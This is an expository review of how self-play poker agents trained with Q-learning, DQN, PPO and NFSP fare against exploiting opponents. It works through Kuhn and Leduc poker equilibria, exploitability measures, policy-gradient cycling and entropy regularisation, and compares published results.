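# Robustness of self-play poker agents to adversarial exploitation: Q-learning, DQN, PPO and NFSP

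## The poker games and what it means to exploit a player

A self-play agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself or copies of itself, without human examples. The method has produced very strong players of chess, Go and poker. Poker poses an extra difficulty because each player holds cards that the other cannot see. A player whose bets always match the strength of their cards reveals how strong they are, so good play requires bluffing at the right rate. Robustness here means how little a self-play agent loses to an opponent that sets out to exploit it. Four learning algorithms recur in this research: Q-learning, its neural-network version DQN (deep Q-network), PPO (proximal policy optimization) and NFSP (neural fictitious self-play).

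Much of the work uses miniature games because the best reply to a given player is easier to compute in them. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) puts Texas hold'em at around 10^18 states, which makes even that calculation hard. A person can do it by hand in Kuhn poker, and a computer can do it exactly in Leduc poker.

### Kuhn poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced poker to three cards and a single bet. The deck holds a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of the two players puts one chip (the ante) into the pot and takes one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either checks, which passes the turn without adding money, or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching the chip or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player can also check or can bet one chip, in which case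 the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot. With six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, a hand can play out in only thirty ways.

Suppose the first player holds the Queen and the second player holds the Jack. The pot starts at two chips. The first player checks. The second player, who would certainly lose a showdown, bets one chip as a bluff. If the first player folds, they lose their one-chip ante. If they call, they win two chips against the Jack but lose two against the King, and they can't tell which card the second player holds. Here the first player calls, both players show their cards, and the first player wins two chips.

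An *information set* consists of all the game situations that look identical to a player, given that player's own card and the betting so far. For the first player, Queen against Jack and Queen against King with the same betting form one information set. Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets. The first player has one for each of the three possible cards at the opening decision, and one for each card after a check and a bet. A *strategy* assigns a probability to every legal action at every information set. A first player holding the Queen must therefore use the same probabilities against the Jack as against the King, because the player does not know which card the opponent holds.

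A *best response* is the strategy that wins the most against one fixed strategy. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The *game value* is what the first player wins on average when both play an equilibrium. All these terms assume a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

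### The equilibrium of Kuhn poker

Kuhn found that the second player has exactly one equilibrium strategy, while the first player has a family of them, one for each value of a number *a* between 0 and 1/3. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026), a paper on a poker agent that learns to exploit weak opponents, uses the same family as its reference player. The entries below are the probabilities of putting a chip in.

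| Card | First player: opening bet | First player: call after check and bet | Second player: bet after a check | Second player: call a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | *a* | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | *a* + 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| King | 3*a* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first player bets three times as often with the King as with the Jack, so a bet is a bluff one time in four. A second player who calls with the Queen therefore wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips the rest of the time, for an average loss of one chip. Folding also loses one chip, so the second player does equally well either way. If the first player bluffed more often, calling with the Queen would be better than folding. If the first player bluffed less, the second player could safely fold every Queen, and the first player would win less with the King. The other fractions in the table are set in a similar way. For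 instance, the second player bluffs with one Jack in three, which makes a first player with the Queen indifferent between calling and folding.

Kuhn drew attention to the solution's use of bluffing with the lowest card and of what he called underbidding, which means checking the King and waiting for the opponent to bet. At *a* = 0 the first player never opens with a bet, and at *a* = 1/3 the first player always bets with the King.

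The value of the game is −1/18 of a chip per hand for the first player, about −0.056, and it is the same for every *a*. The case *a* = 0 is easy to check by hand:

- With the Jack, the first player loses one chip against either card.
- With the Queen, the first player wins 2/3 of a chip on average against the Jack and loses 4/3 against the King.
- With the King, the first player wins 4/3 against the Jack and 1 against the Queen.

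The six results add up to −1/3, so the average over the six equally likely deals is −1/18. Kuhn attributed the first player's disadvantage to having to take the initiative. An agent that loses about 0.056 chips a hand from the first seat in an experiment may therefore be playing perfectly.

### Leduc poker

Southey and colleagues built Leduc hold'em to keep more of the strategy of real poker in a small game. The deck has six cards, two each of Jack, Queen and King. Both players ante one chip and take one private card. After a round of betting, one public card is dealt face up, and a second round of betting follows. Bets and raises have a fixed size, two chips in the first round and four in the second. *Pgx* (2023), which describes a library of game simulators, states that each player may raise once per round, so a player can put in at most 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 chips. At the showdown, a private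 card that pairs the public card wins. Otherwise the higher private card wins, and equal cards split the pot.

A Jack is the worst card before the public card appears and the best possible holding if the public card is also a Jack, so a player has to decide how many chips to put in before knowing what the hand is worth. A player facing a bet can fold, call or raise, whereas Kuhn poker never offers more than two options. Murgoci and colleagues computed an equilibrium numerically and report a value of about −0.0856 chips a hand for the first player, who is again at a slight disadvantage.

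Leduc has many more information sets than Kuhn. If suits do not count, each player has 3 × 3 = 9 in the first round, from three possible cards and three points in the betting at which that player may have to act. Five betting sequences lead to the second round, and with three possible public cards that adds 5 × 3 × 9 = 135, for a total of 144 per player. Published counts do not always match this. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) gives roughly 50 for the first player, although one of its diagnostics records 74 that agents reached in play. Some of the shortfall from 144 may come from situations that trained agents seldom or never enter, but that would not explain why the paper's total is lower than the number its agents reached.

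### Measuring how exploitable an agent is

An agent can do well against an equilibrium player and still be easy for another opponent to beat. For example, a cautious second player in Kuhn poker might never bluff with the Jack and always fold the Queen to a bet. Against an equilibrium opponent, this player wins 1/18 of a chip per hand, the most any second player can, because the opponent's betting frequencies make bluffing and not bluffing equally good. A best response to the cautious player bets every Jack, since the cautious player always folds the Queen, and checks its own Queen, folding it to a bet. Averaged over the six possible deals, the cautious player loses 1/6 of a chip per hand to this opponent, three times what it wins against the equilibrium opponent.

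The best response can itself be exploited. It bets the Jack far too often, so a second player who noticed and started calling with the Queen would profit. Equilibrium play avoids that risk but wins less than it could from flawed opponents. Murgoci and colleagues measured this tradeoff with a set of hand-written opponents. Their equilibrium player won 0.14 chips a hand, averaged over the two seats, from a Kuhn player who always folds, while a best response wins a full chip. Two other opponents broke even against the equilibrium player, but a best response wins 0.25 chips a hand from each. A test match against an equilibrium player is therefore a poor way to look for weaknesses.

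*Exploitability* asks about the worst opponent instead. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as the average winnings of a best response that sits in each seat half the time:

exploitability = (B₁ + B₂) / 2

Here B₁ is what a best response wins per hand from the agent when it acts first, and B₂ is what it wins when it acts second. Against an equilibrium player in Kuhn these are −1/18 and +1/18, which cancel, so the exploitability is zero. Exploitability is never negative. Rudolph and colleagues prefer it to matches between agents because results in poker-like games can be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the matches don't give a ranking.

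A player that chooses among its legal actions with equal probability is a convenient baseline. Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026), in *BluffJAX*, give its exploitability as 0.4583 in Kuhn and 2.3736 in Leduc. The Kuhn figure is easy to confirm. In the first seat, one best response is to bet every hand, which averages −0.5 chips with the Jack, 0.5 with the Queen and 1.5 with the King, or 0.5 overall. In the second seat, the best response bets after every check, calls a bet with the Queen or King and folds the Jack to a bet, for an average of 0.4167. The average across the two seats is 0.4583.

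The check also shows which convention a paper uses. Some papers skip the division by two and report B₁ + B₂, often under the name NashConv, and the same random player then scores 0.9167 in Kuhn and 4.7472 in Leduc. Readers who compare exploitability across papers without checking the convention can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Differences in units are a smaller problem. *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2021) reports Leduc results in thousandths of a big blind, a standard poker unit, and counts the one-chip ante as the big blind, so a loss of 2.37 chips appears there as about 2,370.

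Some strategies are more exploitable than random play. The Kuhn player who always folds loses more than twice as much to a best response as the random player does. In Leduc, Murgoci and colleagues wrote an opponent that mostly checks or calls when it has paired the public card and mostly bets when it has not, which is roughly the reverse of sensible betting. A best response wins 3.2 chips a hand from it. They give 2.375 for the random player, close to the figure from Reddi and colleagues. An agent that scores near the random player may therefore have learned a specific but bad strategy rather than failed to learn.

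Rudolph and colleagues argue that success in a small game like Leduc depends on near-exact probabilities in a handful of recurring situations, whereas an agent in a large game has to act sensibly in vast numbers of situations it has never met. This is a fair objection to assuming that results carry over to full-size poker. It has much less bearing on whether an agent has weaknesses in the small game itself, where exploitability can be calculated exactly.

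### Two kinds of adversary

Writers use "exploitation" and "adversary" for two threats that have little in common. The discussion so far has concerned the first, an opponent that plays by the rules. It sees only its own cards and the betting, chooses only legal actions, and wins because the agent makes mistakes. Even if it knows the agent's whole strategy, it can win no more over the two seats than the agent's exploitability allows. Kujur's review of earlier attacks includes "adversarial policies", which are opponents trained against one particular victim. In poker these also belong to the first threat, provided they win through legal play alone.

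An interferer, by contrast, tampers with the agent's connection to the game, which it can do even if the agent's own strategy contains no mistakes. In Kuhn poker, an interferer could show the agent a King when the agent holds a Jack, or carry out a fold when the agent chooses to call. During training, it could falsify the winnings the agent learns from. It could also remove the call from the list of legal actions before the agent chooses, which is the attack Kujur studies.

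Low exploitability does not protect a player against interference, because exploitability describes a strategy in a fixed game and the interferer changes the game. Kuhn's paper showed that the solution depends on the exact rules. When the bet is twice the ante instead of equal to it, the solution no longer includes bluffing and the game's value to the first player rises from −1/18 to zero. Removing one player's options can have a much larger effect. Suppose the first player follows a perfect equilibrium strategy, but an interferer blocks all of that player's bets and calls. An opponent who always bets then wins the ante every hand, so the first player loses one chip a hand, which is eighteen times the normal loss and the same as the loss of a player who always chooses to fold.

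The two threats also need different measurements. Studies of legal opponents usually report exploitability, averaged over both seats. Kujur reports the average winnings of the agent under attack. That agent always plays in the first seat, and in the main experiments its opponent keeps learning alongside it. The natural baseline for those winnings is the game value, −0.056 in Kuhn and −0.086 in Leduc, and an average loss of one chip is not the same as an exploitability of one.

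## How Q-learning, DQN, PPO and NFSP learn from self-play

A poker hand gives a learning agent one piece of feedback, the number of chips it won or lost at the end. Q-learning, DQN, PPO and NFSP all learn from that number, but they store different things between hands, so they learn different kinds of strategy. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026), a companion to *When Actions Disappear*, uses one agent to play both seats, with separate entries for each player's information sets. Experiments with two separate agents gave identical results.

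### Q-learning

A Q-learning agent keeps a table in which the entry Q(*s*, *a*) is its current estimate of how many chips it will win on average if it takes action *a* at information set *s*. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets with two actions at each, so the table has 24 entries.

During play the agent follows the *epsilon-greedy* rule. With a small probability ε it picks a legal action at random, and otherwise it picks the action with the highest entry. The random picks keep new data coming in for actions that currently look bad. After the hand, the agent corrects the entry for each action it took:

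Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α × (target − Q(*s*, *a*))

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the target. Kujur uses ε = 0.15 and α = 0.1. In standard Q-learning, the target is the reward that follows the action plus the highest entry at the agent's next information set. Heinrich and Silver (2016) also use this form inside NFSP in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*. The companion paper uses a simpler target, the final result of the hand.

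Suppose the first player holds the Queen, checks, calls a bet and loses two chips to the King. If the entry for calling was −0.5, it moves a tenth of the way to −2 and becomes −0.65. With the simpler target, the entry for the opening check also moves a tenth of the way to −2, so a value of −0.2 becomes −0.38.

After training, the agent always takes the action with the highest entry. This can be optimal in a game without hidden information, but in poker an equilibrium player often has to mix two equally good actions. For example, when the first player in Kuhn poker holds the Queen and faces a bet, calling and folding are equally good, and the equilibrium with *a* = 0 requires calling one time in three. Two equal entries don't determine that fraction.

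The entries won't stay equal either. Folding costs exactly one chip, while calling against an equilibrium opponent wins or loses two. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry for calling typically strays about 0.4 chips from its true value of −1, so the agent switches between nearly always calling and nearly always folding, depending on recent luck. With ε at 0.15, its probability of calling is either 92.5% or 7.5%, neither of which is close to a third.

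### What a deterministic strategy costs in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough that we can work out how much a player loses by never randomising. With each card, the first player can bet, check then fold to a bet, or check then call a bet. Three options for each of three cards give 27 deterministic strategies. Calling with the Jack or folding the King can only lose chips compared with the alternative. Excluding strategies that do either leaves twelve.

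One can find a best response to each of the twelve by considering one card at a time. Against that response, five of them lose 1/6 of a chip per hand, three lose 1/3 and four lose 1/2. A deterministic first player can therefore guarantee losing no more than 1/6 of a chip per hand on average, three times the 1/18 that a randomising player can guarantee.

One of the five is to check every card and then call only with the King. The second player's best reply is to bet the Jack and the King after a check, and to check the Queen. The six deals then go as follows:

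| First player | Second player | Play | Result for first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | both check | −1 |
| Jack | King | check, bet, fold | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | check, bluff, fold | −1 |
| Queen | King | check, bet, fold | −1 |
| King | Jack | check, bluff, call | +2 |
| King | Queen | both check | +1 |

The results add up to −1, or an average of −1/6 per hand. The second player profits by bluffing with every Jack. The bluff loses an extra chip against the King, but against the Queen it wins one chip instead of losing one.

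If the first player responds by calling with the Queen as well, the second player can stop bluffing and bet only the King, and the first player again loses 1/6 of a chip per hand. But a first player who folds the Queen two-thirds of the time and otherwise calls loses only 1/18 of a chip per hand, whether or not the second player bluffs. This mixture of the two strategies is the equilibrium at *a* = 0.

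A short formula covers all these cases. Let *c* be the probability that the first player calls with the Queen and *b* the probability that the second player bluffs with the Jack after a check, with both players otherwise following the equilibrium at *a* = 0. The first player's average result per hand is

−1/18 + ½ (*b* − 1/3)(*c* − 1/3)

At *c* = 1/3 the second term is zero, so the second player's bluffing rate makes no difference. The second player does best with *b* = 1 when *c* = 0 and with *b* = 0 when *c* = 1, and the result is −1/6 in both cases.

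### DQN

A table becomes impractical when a game has too many information sets to visit each one often. DQN replaces the table with a neural network that takes a description of the information set and outputs one estimated value per action. Heinrich and Silver encode a Leduc information set as 30 numbers that record the cards and the betting. Because the network uses the same weights for every information set, training on one hand also changes its estimates for similar hands.

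After each action the agent stores a *transition* in a memory called the *replay buffer*. The transition consists of the information set, the action, the reward and the next information set. To learn, the agent draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average of

(reward + highest Q′ at the next information set − Q(*s*, *a*))²

Training on random batches keeps the network from being pulled towards the most recent transitions, which tend to be similar. Q′ comes from the *target network*, an older copy of the main network that the program refreshes only at intervals. Without it, every adjustment to the main network would also move the target. Kujur's DQN agents keep 20,000 to 50,000 transitions, draw 64 to 128 at a time and refresh the target network every 500 to 1,000 hands. They start by playing entirely at random and gradually lower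 ε to 0.05.

Like Q-learning, DQN learns a deterministic strategy. Self-play also undermines its replay buffer, because DQN was designed for a fixed environment. A self-play opponent keeps changing, so the buffer fills with hands played against earlier versions of that opponent. Heinrich and Silver add that the agent gathers all its experience from its own epsilon-greedy play, which covers a narrow range of situations and changes abruptly whenever a different action becomes the highest-valued one.

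Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, trained a DQN agent in a version of Leduc with a full 52-card deck. Its opponent changed strategy during training using counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for computing poker equilibria. DQN won more than 55% of hands at first, then settled between 46% and 49% as the CFR agent adapted. The researchers attributed the drop partly to the changing opponent.

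They also found that DQN bluffs, though less often than CFR. A deterministic strategy like DQN's can bluff some of the time by always bluffing with certain weak cards and never with others. An opponent who can't see the card then faces something close to random bluffing. Thirteen ranks provide enough weak cards for this, but in Kuhn poker the Jack is the only sensible card to bluff with, so a deterministic player bluffs with it either always or never.

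### PPO

PPO stores its strategy as action probabilities and adjusts them directly during training. It is a *policy gradient* method, which makes an action more likely if its result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. The *advantage*, written *A*, is the result minus the expected result. Kujur's small-game version keeps a table of preferences, converts them into probabilities, and calculates the advantage as the hand's result minus a running average of past results.

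Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to reuse each batch of experience for several updates without letting the strategy change too much. They compare the new probability of an action with its probability when the agent gathered the data:

*r* = π_new(*a* | *s*) / π_old(*a* | *s*)

The agent then adjusts its strategy to increase the average of

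min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) × *A* )

Here "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and δ is usually 0.2. Suppose the old probability of calling with the Queen was 30% and a call won more than expected. Raising the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 36%. If the call did worse than expected, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 24%. Taking the minimum lets the update correct a probability that has moved the wrong way. For example, if the call did well but its probability has fallen to 20%, the unclipped term applies and the update can still raise it.

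*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio past the limit but does not prevent the ratio from going past it. Clipping still made a large difference in the original tests on simulated robots. On a scale where a random strategy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit.

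PPO implementations often add an *entropy bonus*. Entropy measures how random a choice is. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely, so the bonus discourages the agent from settling on one action too early. Kujur gives the bonus a weight of 0.01.

Unlike Q-learning and DQN, PPO can represent a strategy that calls one time in three, but learning that frequency from sampled hands is harder. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with matching pennies, in which two players secretly choose heads or tails and the first player wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ. Against an opponent who picks each side half the time, both choices are worth zero on average. Yet every round produces an estimated advantage of +1 or −1, because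 the estimate includes the effect of the opponent's random choice.

This noise fades in ordinary single-agent tasks as the agent becomes more certain of its actions, but it remains in poker because players at equilibrium continue to randomise. Fan and Farina reduce it by averaging over the actions that players might have taken later in the hand, whereas PPO uses only the actions they took.

### Why policy gradients can cycle

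Even without noise, two policy gradient learners may never settle. By the formula for the Queen and the Jack, the first player gains by calling more whenever *b* is above 1/3, and the second player gains by bluffing more whenever *c* is below 1/3. If the second player bluffs too often, the first player starts to call more. Once *c* passes 1/3, bluffing loses money, so the second player bluffs less. Once *b* falls below 1/3, calling loses money too, so the first player folds more until *c* drops below 1/3 and bluffing is profitable again.

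If both players change their probabilities in proportion to what they stand to gain, with very small steps, *b* and *c* trace a circle around the equilibrium point (1/3, 1/3). With larger steps they spiral outwards, because each step moves in a straight line off the curve. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, note that such plain gradient learning cycles or diverges for any step size above zero. PPO's clipped updates follow a different path, but clipping shortens the steps without changing their direction. Rudolph and colleagues describe cycling, divergence and chaotic behaviour as the general pattern for policy gradient methods in naive self-play.

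The final strategy then depends on when training stops. An agent that stops at *c* = 0 or *c* = 1 can guarantee only −1/6, like the deterministic player in the table. Over a full circle, though, *b* and *c* each average exactly 1/3.

### NFSP

NFSP builds on *fictitious play*, a procedure from the 1950s in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average strategy so far. In the Kuhn example, if the second player has bluffed with more than a third of their Jacks on average, the first player's best response is to call with every Queen. Each best response can be deterministic, and the players may keep switching between extremes, but in two-player zero-sum games their average strategies converge to an equilibrium.

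Heinrich and Silver adapted this procedure to neural networks. An NFSP agent has two of them. The first is a DQN-style network that learns the best response, and the second learns the agent's average strategy. One hand goes as follows:

1. Before the hand, the agent chooses which strategy to play. With probability η, the *anticipatory parameter*, it plays its current best response, with some random exploration. Otherwise it plays its average strategy.
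2. It stores every transition from the hand in a replay buffer.
3. If it played the best response, it also records each information set and the action it took there in a second memory.
4. It trains the first network on the replay buffer, as in DQN, and trains the second to give high probability to the actions in the second memory.

Step 4 uses *supervised learning* for the average strategy. The network imitates the recorded actions, regardless of how many chips they won. If a third of the recorded actions for the Queen facing a bet are calls, the network learns to call a third of the time. The resulting strategy is properly randomised, even though every recorded action came from a learner that nearly always picks the highest-valued action.

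The average has to weight each past strategy by how often it reaches a situation. A strategy that opens with a bet on every King never checks a King and then faces a bet, so its plan for that situation should get zero weight. Recording only actions from hands actually played produces this weighting. The record must also represent all of training equally, so the second memory uses *reservoir sampling*, which gives every past action the same chance of remaining once the memory is full. When Heinrich and Silver kept only recent actions, learning diverged.

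Heinrich and Silver set η to 0.1, the usual value, as does Kujur. At zero, the agent would never play its best response and would have nothing to record. At one, it would always play its best response, making it a DQN agent with a second network that averages its play. Heinrich and Silver tested η = 1 and found that this average did not approach an equilibrium either. At η = 0.5, progress stalled. Averaging helps only if the agent also plays the average strategy most of the time, because then the opponent changes slowly enough for the first network to learn a good response.

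Fictitious play learns slowly. The thousandth best response changes the average strategy by only a thousandth, so early mistakes take a long time to fade. Rudolph and colleagues point out that every round also requires a new best response, which is a learning problem in itself. NFSP avoids solving each one fully by letting both networks learn continuously, but the best response then lags behind the average strategy it should exploit. With η at 0.1, only about 1,000 of every 10,000 hands add to an agent's record of its average strategy.

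### Entropy regularisation and magnetic mirror descent

Averaging is not the only way to deal with the cycle. *Regularisation* means adding a term to a learner's objective that favours some strategies over others whatever they win, and the entropy bonus in PPO is an example. Sokota and colleagues studied this effect with an algorithm called *magnetic mirror descent*. At each information set, the new strategy π_new is the one that maximises

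(average value of the actions under π) − τ × KL(π, ρ) − (1/β) × KL(π, π_old)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when the two are the same. Each term has its own job:

- The first term favours actions that currently win more chips, as in any policy gradient method.
- The second penalises distance from a fixed reference strategy ρ, the "magnet". The number τ sets the strength of the pull.
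- The third penalises distance from the previous strategy, so a small β means small steps.

For a finite list of actions the solution has a closed form. The new probability of each action is proportional to

[ π_old(*a*) × ρ(*a*)^(τβ) × e^(β*q*(*a*)) ]^(1/(1+τβ))

where *q*(*a*) is the current value of the action. If ρ gives every action the same probability, the second term works as an entropy bonus.

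The pull moves the two Kuhn players a little closer to a resting point at every step, whereas without it they circle the equilibrium or drift away from it. Sokota and colleagues prove that the distance shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + τβ per step, provided β is small enough. The proof covers games with a single decision, and larger games if the players update whole plans in a particular mathematical form. The evidence for the simpler version, which updates each information set separately, is experimental.

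The resting point is a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player maximises their winnings plus a reward for randomness, so it differs slightly from a Nash equilibrium. In the Kuhn example, with τ = 0.1, an even reference strategy and the rest of both strategies fixed, the closed form settles at a calling rate of about 39% and a bluffing rate of about 31%, instead of the Nash equilibrium's one third for each. An opponent who then never bluffs wins about 0.009 chips per hand more than against a perfect player. The best deterministic strategy gives up much more, an extra 0.11 chips per hand.

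A weaker pull moves the resting point closer to equilibrium but also weakens the friction. At τ = 0.01, the calling rate settles at about 34%. The largest step the proof allows is also proportional to τ, so a pull ten times weaker makes the guaranteed progress per step about a hundred times smaller. One remedy is to start with a strong pull and reduce it over time, but *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses magnetic mirror descent to train game-playing agents, reports that no convergence proof is known for that schedule.

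Rudolph and colleagues argue that PPO already has a counterpart to each of the three terms. It maximises expected winnings, its entropy bonus pulls the strategy towards even probabilities, and clipping restrains the size of each step. The match is approximate, because clipping and a KL penalty restrain the strategy in different ways. They accept that this difference matters in small games that require precise probabilities, but doubt it matters much with neural networks.

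On this view, PPO's poor reputation in poker-like games may be due more to its settings than to the method. Magnetic mirror descent worked well with a stronger entropy term than researchers normally use in single-agent tasks, while Schulman and colleagues used no entropy bonus in their simulated-robot comparisons. Rudolph and colleagues therefore hypothesised that a properly tuned PPO would match or beat NFSP and other algorithms built specifically for hidden information.

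## How much a legal opponent can win from each algorithm

In either seat of Kuhn poker, a deterministic Q-learning or DQN agent loses at least 1/6 of a chip per hand to a best response. A second player who avoids plain mistakes must still decide whether to bluff with the Jack after a check, whether to bet the Queen after a check, and whether to call a bet with the Queen. Of the eight deterministic combinations of these choices, four lose 1/6 of a chip per hand to a best response, three lose 1/3 and one loses 1/2.

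The least exploitable deterministic agent in Kuhn therefore has an exploitability of 1/6, or about 0.167. A random player's exploitability is 0.458, so even ideal training of a deterministic agent reduces it by less than two-thirds. PPO and NFSP have no such floor because both can store probabilities, but how close they get to zero has to be measured by experiment.

### NFSP and DQN in Leduc

Heinrich and Silver trained NFSP in Leduc poker in 2016 and measured an exploitability of 0.06. They define exploitability as an average payoff, which suggests that they divided the total for the two players by two. If so, a best response wins about a fortieth as much from NFSP as from a random player. They started with one hidden layer of 64 neurons and then tried other sizes. Exploitability fell steadily as the networks grew. Fictitious play with exact calculations needs about 1,000 rounds to reach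 0.06.

DQN did much worse in the same game. Heinrich and Silver trained it with twelve combinations of learning rate, exploration and memory, and kept the best result. DQN's deterministic strategy was still highly exploitable, and its average strategy did not approach an equilibrium. They published these results only as curves, so the size of the gap is hard to state.

NFSP failed to converge without a full record of its past actions, and it stalled when it played its best response half the time. Its performance became noisy when the record favoured recent actions but kept some of the old ones.

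Further tests added deliberate errors to exact fictitious play, which uses no neural networks. With some probability, the best-response calculation used the value of a random action instead of the best one. More noise made the results worse, but exploitability kept falling at every noise level. Errors in the averaging did more damage. When each new best response received the same weight, instead of a smaller weight each round, progress seemed to level off. When each player responded only to the opponent's latest strategy, with no averaging, play did not converge. NFSP can apparently tolerate a rough best response as long as it averages past play accurately.

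Heinrich and Silver also trained NFSP in limit Texas hold'em, where they measured it only in matches. It lost 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the three best programs from a 2014 competition. A player who always folds loses 750. The version in these matches always took the action with the highest probability in the average strategy, so it never randomised. In matches against one of the three programs during training, this version lost about 20, while a version that sampled its actions from the average strategy lost about 50.

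Dropping the less likely actions probably removes some of the network's mistakes, which helps against an opponent that is not looking for patterns. It also removes the mixing that protects a player against opponents that exploit patterns. The version that did better in the matches might therefore well be easier for a best response to exploit.

### PPO and a Q-network with and without averaging

In 2026, Reddi and colleagues trained newer algorithms, including PPO and PQN (parallelised Q-network), on Kuhn and Leduc poker, using 10 million samples of self-play and ten random seeds for each. PQN is a relative of DQN that collects its data from 1,024 games running in parallel. They also trained versions of NFSP in which PPO or PQN, instead of DQN, learned the best response.

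Plain PPO and PQN did clearly better than random play in Kuhn, but their exploitability tended to oscillate, as one would expect when learners circle an equilibrium while adapting to each other. The NFSP versions were less exploitable in both games but still did not reach an equilibrium in Leduc. Apart from the random player's scores, the results appear only as plotted curves.

The published settings may partly explain the shortfall in Leduc. Each training round collects 64 steps from each of 1,024 games, so 10 million samples allow only about 150 rounds. The average-strategy network takes two training steps per round, or roughly 300 in the whole run. Heinrich and Silver's schedule would give it more than 150,000 steps for the same amount of play. The two groups used different optimisers and batch sizes, so the counts are not strictly comparable, but 300 updates may be too few for the network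 to learn the average of the strategies it is trained on.

Hidden information was also hard for Deep CFR, a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation. Reddi and colleagues found that it came close to an equilibrium in Kuhn but did poorly in Leduc, and they suspect that errors in the network's estimates matter more in Leduc.

### Tuned PPO in larger games

To test their hypothesis about tuned PPO, Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in five games much larger than Leduc:

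- *Liar's dice*: each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns making ever higher claims about all four dice until one challenges the other.
- *Phantom tic-tac-toe*: ordinary tic-tac-toe, except that players can't see each other's marks. A player who picks an occupied square finds out and must choose again.
- *Dark hex*: a game on a 3 × 3 board in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges, again without seeing the other's pieces.
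- *Abrupt* versions of the last two, in which a player who picks an occupied space loses the turn.

The study compared seven algorithms, including PPO, NFSP and magnetic mirror descent. It tried 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm in each game, with three seeds per combination, for a total of 5,250 training runs. It then retrained the five best combinations for each algorithm in each game with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. The best of 50 noisy results is partly due to luck, and retraining with new seeds removes that advantage. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

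PPO, magnetic mirror descent and a third policy gradient method had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly level with one another. NFSP came close to them or matched them in a few cases but was usually more exploitable. The researchers plotted the exploitabilities rather than listing them. They did list the results of matches between the trained agents, in which a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1:

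| Game | Information sets (millions) | PPO's average result against NFSP |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 15.7 | +0.09 |
| Dark hex | 6.1 | +0.22 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 27.3 | +0.19 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 | +0.28 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 | +0.10 |

Liar's dice and dark hex cannot end in a draw, so these results can be converted directly to win rates. PPO won about 54 or 55% of its games against NFSP in liar's dice and 61% in dark hex.

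Part of NFSP's exploitability may come from fictitious play itself. Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play with exact best responses and exact averages, which rules out neural network error as a cause. After 512 rounds, its exploitability was 0.19 in abrupt dark hex, 0.10 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.29 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe. A modern form of CFR reached about 0.001 or less in all three. Their formula for this calculation adds the results for the two seats without halving the sum, so the figures may be twice what the usual convention would give. Halving them would affect both methods equally.

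Dark hex is an exception, and fictitious play solves it almost exactly. The first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so an agent that learns this strategy doesn't need to randomize when it moves first. When it moves second, every strategy loses to perfect play. Dark hex is therefore a poor substitute for poker, where opponents can exploit a predictable player.

### The weight of the entropy bonus

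PPO's results depended heavily on the entropy bonus. Across the five games, Rudolph and colleagues found that policy gradient methods were least exploitable on average when the bonus's weight was between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven widely used libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. A researcher who adds PPO to a comparison with default settings will therefore usually test it with a weight that is too low for these games, at most a fifth of the lowest value in that range.

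In the simplified Kuhn example, a strong bonus makes the first player only slightly more exploitable. Doubling the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the first player's calling rate with the Queen from about 39% to about 44%, which increases the gain for an opponent who stops bluffing from about 0.009 to 0.018 chips per hand. The best deterministic first player gives up about six times the latter amount.

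If the bonus is too weak, the learners can cycle, and how much an opponent can win is unpredictable. If nobody can test the agent against a best response, a small, steady bias is probably safer than cycling.

### Why PPO does badly in one study and well in the other

BluffJAX seems to show that PPO needs NFSP's averaging, while Rudolph and colleagues found that PPO outperformed NFSP. These results are compatible because the studies tested different things.

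The two studies differ most clearly in how they tuned PPO. In their published settings, Reddi and colleagues appear to set the entropy bonus to zero, and they used the same settings for all their games. Their plain PPO therefore had little to stop it from cycling, and averaging its past play was a natural way to correct this. Rudolph and colleagues started from a strong entropy bonus, varied it, and chose the settings that gave the lowest exploitability, so their PPO cycled less and averaging had less to correct.

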